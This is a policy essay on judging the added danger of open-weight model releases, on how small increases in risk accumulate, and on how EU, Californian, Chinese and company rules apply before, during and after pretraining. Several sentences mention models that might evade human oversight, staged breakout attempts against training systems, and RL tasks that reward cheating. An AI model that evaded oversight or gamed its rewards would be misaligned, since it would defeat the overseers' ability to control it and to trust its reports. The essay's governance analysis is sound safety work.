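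The comparison has to measure the dangerous ability itself and treat the models fairly. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but tested rival open models without that training. This underestimates the rivals and so exaggerates how much danger gpt-oss adds, which is the safer error. A developer would underestimate the added danger if it compared its own model, refusals included, with a rival stripped of its safeguards.

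A similar average score is also not enough. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on difficult steps in chemical and biological attacks.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

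Model A equalled or beat Muse Spark on two of the three types, so Meta could have argued in April that publishing would add little. But an attacker could use Model A for biology and Muse Spark for chemistry, and do better than with either alone. OpenAI's claim for gpt-oss had a similar weakness. Another open model matched or nearly matched it on most biology tests, but gpt-oss was clearly better than its rivals on one about faults in laboratory work.

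Cost and convenience matter too. Wallace and colleagues mention how easily people can run and retrain a model, and how often it invents facts. Meta designed Muse Spark Open to run on two Apple desktop computers. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many parameters, so even if the two models had the same dangerous abilities, more people could use Muse Spark Open without an outside host.

Developers often lack the information to make the comparison. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without comparable evaluations. According to an October 2026 SemiAnalysis report cited by Kiến Thức, leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for 3.6% of 857 models, or about 31.

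Even when each comparison is correct, small increases add up, as Williams and colleagues warned. Let *H*₀ be the expected yearly harm before any of these releases, and *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on the harm after each one. Each developer counts only the harm that its own release adds, but the additions sum to the whole increase:

(*H*₁ − *H*₀) + (*H*₂ − *H*₁) + … + (*H*ₙ − *H*ₙ₋₁) = *H*ₙ − *H*₀

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some scale of dangerous ability, the hazard threshold is 100, and every developer considers it acceptable to release a model that scores up to 10% higher than the best open one. If each release uses the full 10%, the best score is about 97 after five releases and 106 after the sixth, which crosses the threshold even though every developer kept to its rule.

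Open models' scores on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, rose from 24% for GLM-5.2 to 74.7% for K3.1 Pro within a few months. The test conditions may differ, and nobody has shown that these developers justified their releases by comparison with existing open models. Still, a developer that compared its model only with the latest open release would have accepted a much higher level of hacking ability in November than in July.

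Özcan and colleagues call this kind of comparison a "moving target". Wallace and colleagues, whose study helped OpenAI make such a comparison, also warn that a series of open releases could reach high or critical levels without any clear jump. They recommend considering total risk as well as added risk. A developer could do this by combining a fixed-date baseline with an absolute limit that no comparison can override.

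In the example, an absolute limit of 100 would stop only the sixth developer. That developer would have to delay its model, alter it or offer it through its own servers, while attackers could still download a model that scores 97. Withholding the sixth model would prevent less harm than withholding the first five would have, so a limit works best when developers agree on it before any of them gets close to it.

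## What frameworks and laws require before training

An absolute limit on dangerous abilities works best when developers accept it early, and laws or published company frameworks usually bind them to it. Most of these rules take effect once a model exists and can be tested. Some apply during training, but very few apply before it, when the developer chooses the training data.

### Duties before training starts

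The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest duty before training. Its strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that the model will meet it. The law firm Steptoe explains that the duty can apply before training ends, because developers reserve computing capacity in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the number of operations before they start a large run.

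For most language models, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two make the prediction, and the other four work backward from the error to adjust the weights. Pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters on 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Olmo 3, takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the legal limit of 10²⁵. A run with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would just exceed it. The total counted toward the limit also includes later training and the computation used to generate synthetic data.

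The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. It does not have to describe the hazardous text in the corpus or the abilities the developer expects.

The Commission has also endorsed a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. According to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, the first draft would have made developers report models with systemic risk two weeks before training began. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), instead requires a signatory to complete its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. A developer that estimates its computation on the day it freezes the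 corpus and then uses all the time allowed could finish its first framework six weeks into pretraining.

Developers that sign the Code must define tiers of risk in their framework and describe the protections that each tier would need. They must also include a forecast of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and developers can use forecasts made with other companies.

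This is close to the estimate of *p* needed for a forecast-based filtering decision. Suppose a company reports a 20% chance of passing its next biology tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year. If it freezes a corpus today and expects test results in nine months, the chance of passing the tier by then is around 40%. In the earlier example, that would justify even a filter costing 10% of the run. But the Code doesn't tie the forecast to the corpus freeze, so a company could report these figures without filtering the data. The company must show the framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and the Office could then ask why the data wasn't filtered.

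California came closer to regulating the start of training. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to include tests and explain how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

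An early version of the bill went further, requiring the developer to judge before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. That judgment had to allow for a safety margin and for changes others might make later. This would have made the forecast a legal test at about the time a developer chooses its data. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

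The final bill could still have encouraged developers to filter the training data of open-weight models. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the developer's protocol had to account for the risks from further training. A developer planning to publish its weights would have had few measures besides filtering to address those risks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that rules aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Protein models lend some support to his argument, since they can raise concerns about viruses while using far less computation than a large language model.

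Amodei proposed a new pre-training requirement on November 30, 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that companies would have to assess safety, alignment and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), regulators could also block training if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a power to block the deployment of dangerous models.

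The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory assessments but doubts anyone could design one that would be hard for companies to game. As an example, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's current law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other critics want much more. Congressman Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

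Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety or security by January. Anthropic chose the date and the standard itself, so competitors have no duty to do the same.

### Duties during training

Developers that sign the EU Code must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of computation or at the end of a training stage. They must also decide whether to continue development based on whether the risks are acceptable, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes. These tests can stop a run or change choices in mid-training and reinforcement learning (RL), but they come too late to change the text the model has already learned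 from.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. In the case of Astra, for example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused RL on models meant for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold. The company also aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

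These steps protect the outside world from a model in training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI plans to build alignment and security safeguards into development earlier, though these may not include filtering the training data.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says these documents should ideally become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because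 they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in four steps:

1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it.
2. A colleague outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the team responds.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
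4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

This procedure gives a sceptic a defined role and each reviewer a veto, which few company frameworks do as clearly. But OpenAI reviews training data mainly for faulty tasks that reward cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL. By the time RL begins, the pretrained model already has most of its factual knowledge of biology.

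OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. Pretraining happens in the research stage, so both reviews come after the pretraining corpus is frozen. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system.

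A safety case for pretraining would need different evidence because the developer could not test the finished model. It would have to combine the previous model's results, a forecast, small-scale tests of the filter, and a plan in case the forecast is wrong. METR already asks for something similar in its template for developers behind the frontier.

OpenAI has since proposed common industry standards, under which a company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever its models are about to pass a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

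perplexity = *e*^(average prediction error per token)

A lower number is better. If a model typically gives the correct next token a 10% chance, for example, its perplexity is 10.

Small trial runs predict perplexity well, so developers could estimate before pretraining whether a model would pass a perplexity threshold. This makes perplexity a more practical trigger for early decisions than most tests of dangerous abilities. But it is a poor measure of any one danger. Removing a small set of virology documents would hardly change a model's average perplexity, even if it removed most of the hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI would focus the criteria for its first threshold on how well people can monitor a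 model, which is separate from what the model knows about weapons.

### Duties before release

California replaced the vetoed bill with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release.

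Some of these duties apply before release. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights and handles the risks of using its models internally. The company must also regularly send summaries of its assessments of these internal-use risks to the state. None of these duties requires the company to make a forecast before training or explain how it chose its data. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach.

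OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices match California's law and the EU Code. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. For these legal purposes, the company's process begins with a model it has already trained.

The 10²⁶ threshold also misses many models whose weights anyone can download. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of California's. A developer such as Moonshot AI could therefore have duties in Europe and none under SB 53, even if it had the strongest open model in the world.

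*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that the EU's usual exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The European Commission can fine developers that break the rules up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The rules cover people who modify published models in much less detail. According to Steptoe, the Commission's rough test for when they take on a developer's duties is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. EleutherAI's attack on its filtered models used about 0.05% as many tokens as their original training, so someone who restored hazardous knowledge this way would probably not take on the original developer's duties. This makes it more important for the developer to act before publication.

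Google DeepMind and Meta also tie their strongest commitments to what a model can do. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model reaches a critical capability level. It also reviews one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under Meta's July 2025 framework, the company would not release a model that reached its High threshold, and would stop developing one that reached its Critical threshold and could not be made safer. Neither company committed to filtering training data based on a forecast of a model's capabilities.

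China's draft rules take another approach. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. A company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

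Before pretraining, a developer chooses the number of parameters and can estimate the computation. It can't know its model's ranking until later, because the ranking also depends on what competitors release. While the ministries prepare the final list, exporters must register covered exports in advance.

China's proposed export controls may have little effect on open models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, but open-source projects could receive automatic licences. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry says it is worried about technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code without human help. This gives developers a reason to limit hacking ability before they apply for a licence.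 Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot AI and Tencent have since released models with reduced offensive abilities.

Part of China's draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A company hoping to sell such technology abroad would therefore have to keep that data out of the training corpus from the start. The rule is meant to protect state information, so the company could comply and still train on every published virology paper.

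According to Ding and Anderson, an official at China's top economic planning body also said in November that the country intends to build security measures into the development process. These measures could eventually include rules on training data, but so far the plan is only a general aim.

The table sorts the main duties and proposals by when they apply.

| Duty or proposal | When it applies | Status | Effect on the pretraining corpus |
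|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's safety protocol | Before training | Vetoed in 2024 | Could have encouraged filtering |
| Amodei's risk assessment | Before training or internal use | Proposed | Could include a filtering decision |
| EU notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the condition | In force | None directly |
| Forecasts in the EU Code | In the company's framework, reviewed at least yearly after release | Voluntary | Could guide the next corpus |
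| Tests at set points in the EU Code | During training | Voluntary | Only for a later run |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Before and during RL | Company guidelines | None |
| SB 53's model report | By release | In force | None directly |
| China's export licences | Before export | Draft, with interim registration | Could exclude sensitive national data |

### Whether the law should require a filtering decision

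None of these rules requires a developer to filter out hazardous text, or even to decide before freezing the training corpus whether to filter it. The EU Code comes closest to such a requirement. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) both list filtering and cleaning training data among the examples of suitable safeguards. A developer that signs the Code can choose other safeguards if they make the risk acceptable.

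The main reason to require more before training is that a regulator that first sees a model shortly before release can block it or demand better classifiers, but can't easily change what the model learned in pretraining. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the regulator may have to choose between a costly delay and a dangerous release.

Competition is another reason. A company pays the full cost of a filter, while most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. In the earlier open-weight example, filtering was worth about 8.5% of the run's cost when the developer counted all of the harm. If it counted only a tenth, filtering would be worth

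0.4 × (0.02 × 60 + 0.01 × 200) ≈ 1.3%

A developer that thought this way would reject a filter costing 2%, even though its value to society would be more than four times its cost. A common rule would also keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones, which is part of OpenAI's argument for shared standards.

One argument against requiring filtering is that the evidence on it comes mostly from small models. Lawmakers could force companies to spend money on a weak safeguard and then treat the result as safe. Prović points out that very specific rules can become obsolete before they take effect, and filtering methods are changing quickly.

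A requirement would also be hard to define. If the law only required developers to filter hazardous biology, a company could comply by removing a few obvious documents. Under a strict standard, filtering might remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need. The EU Code's introduction encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. A strict rule on hacking would be worse still, because it could weaken a model's ordinary programming ability.

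The size thresholds in current laws would also apply the filtering rule to the wrong models. Prović writes that the EU's threshold covered about 33 models in 2025, although the Code's drafters intended its strictest rules for five to 15 companies. Some of those models were probably too weak to need a filter, while a small model trained on viral genomes could be exempt.

Experts have mostly favoured other measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists on 27 measures. Support was strongest for incident reporting and for outside audits and risk assessments before deployment, with more than 60% agreement across four areas of risk. The survey came before EleutherAI's main results on filtering, so the same experts might answer differently now.

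A more modest rule would require a decision and leave its content to the developer. Before the corpus freeze, a developer of a large model would give the regulator a confidential record with:

- its estimate of the chance that the finished model will cross each hazard threshold, and the reasons for it
- the subjects it will filter, how it tested the filter, and its reasons for leaving other subjects in
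- whether it plans to publish the weights
- what it will do if later tests contradict the forecast.

A record of pre-training forecasts would cost little next to a training run, and the EU Code already calls for some of the same information. It would let regulators compare forecasts with results, which outsiders can't do today. If, before each of six runs, a company estimated a 5% chance that the model would cross a biology threshold, and three of the models crossed it, an auditor would have good reason to distrust the company's seventh estimate.

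Companies could file careful-looking paperwork and change nothing, as thezvi fears with risk reports. To make that harder, an independent evaluator could check samples of the removed and remaining text, and an open-weight developer that chose not to filter could be required to show, before publication, that further training does not make the model dangerous. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for frontier safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could try out such a record before any legislature makes it compulsory, although its founders mostly offer closed models and the rule would matter most for companies that publish their weights.
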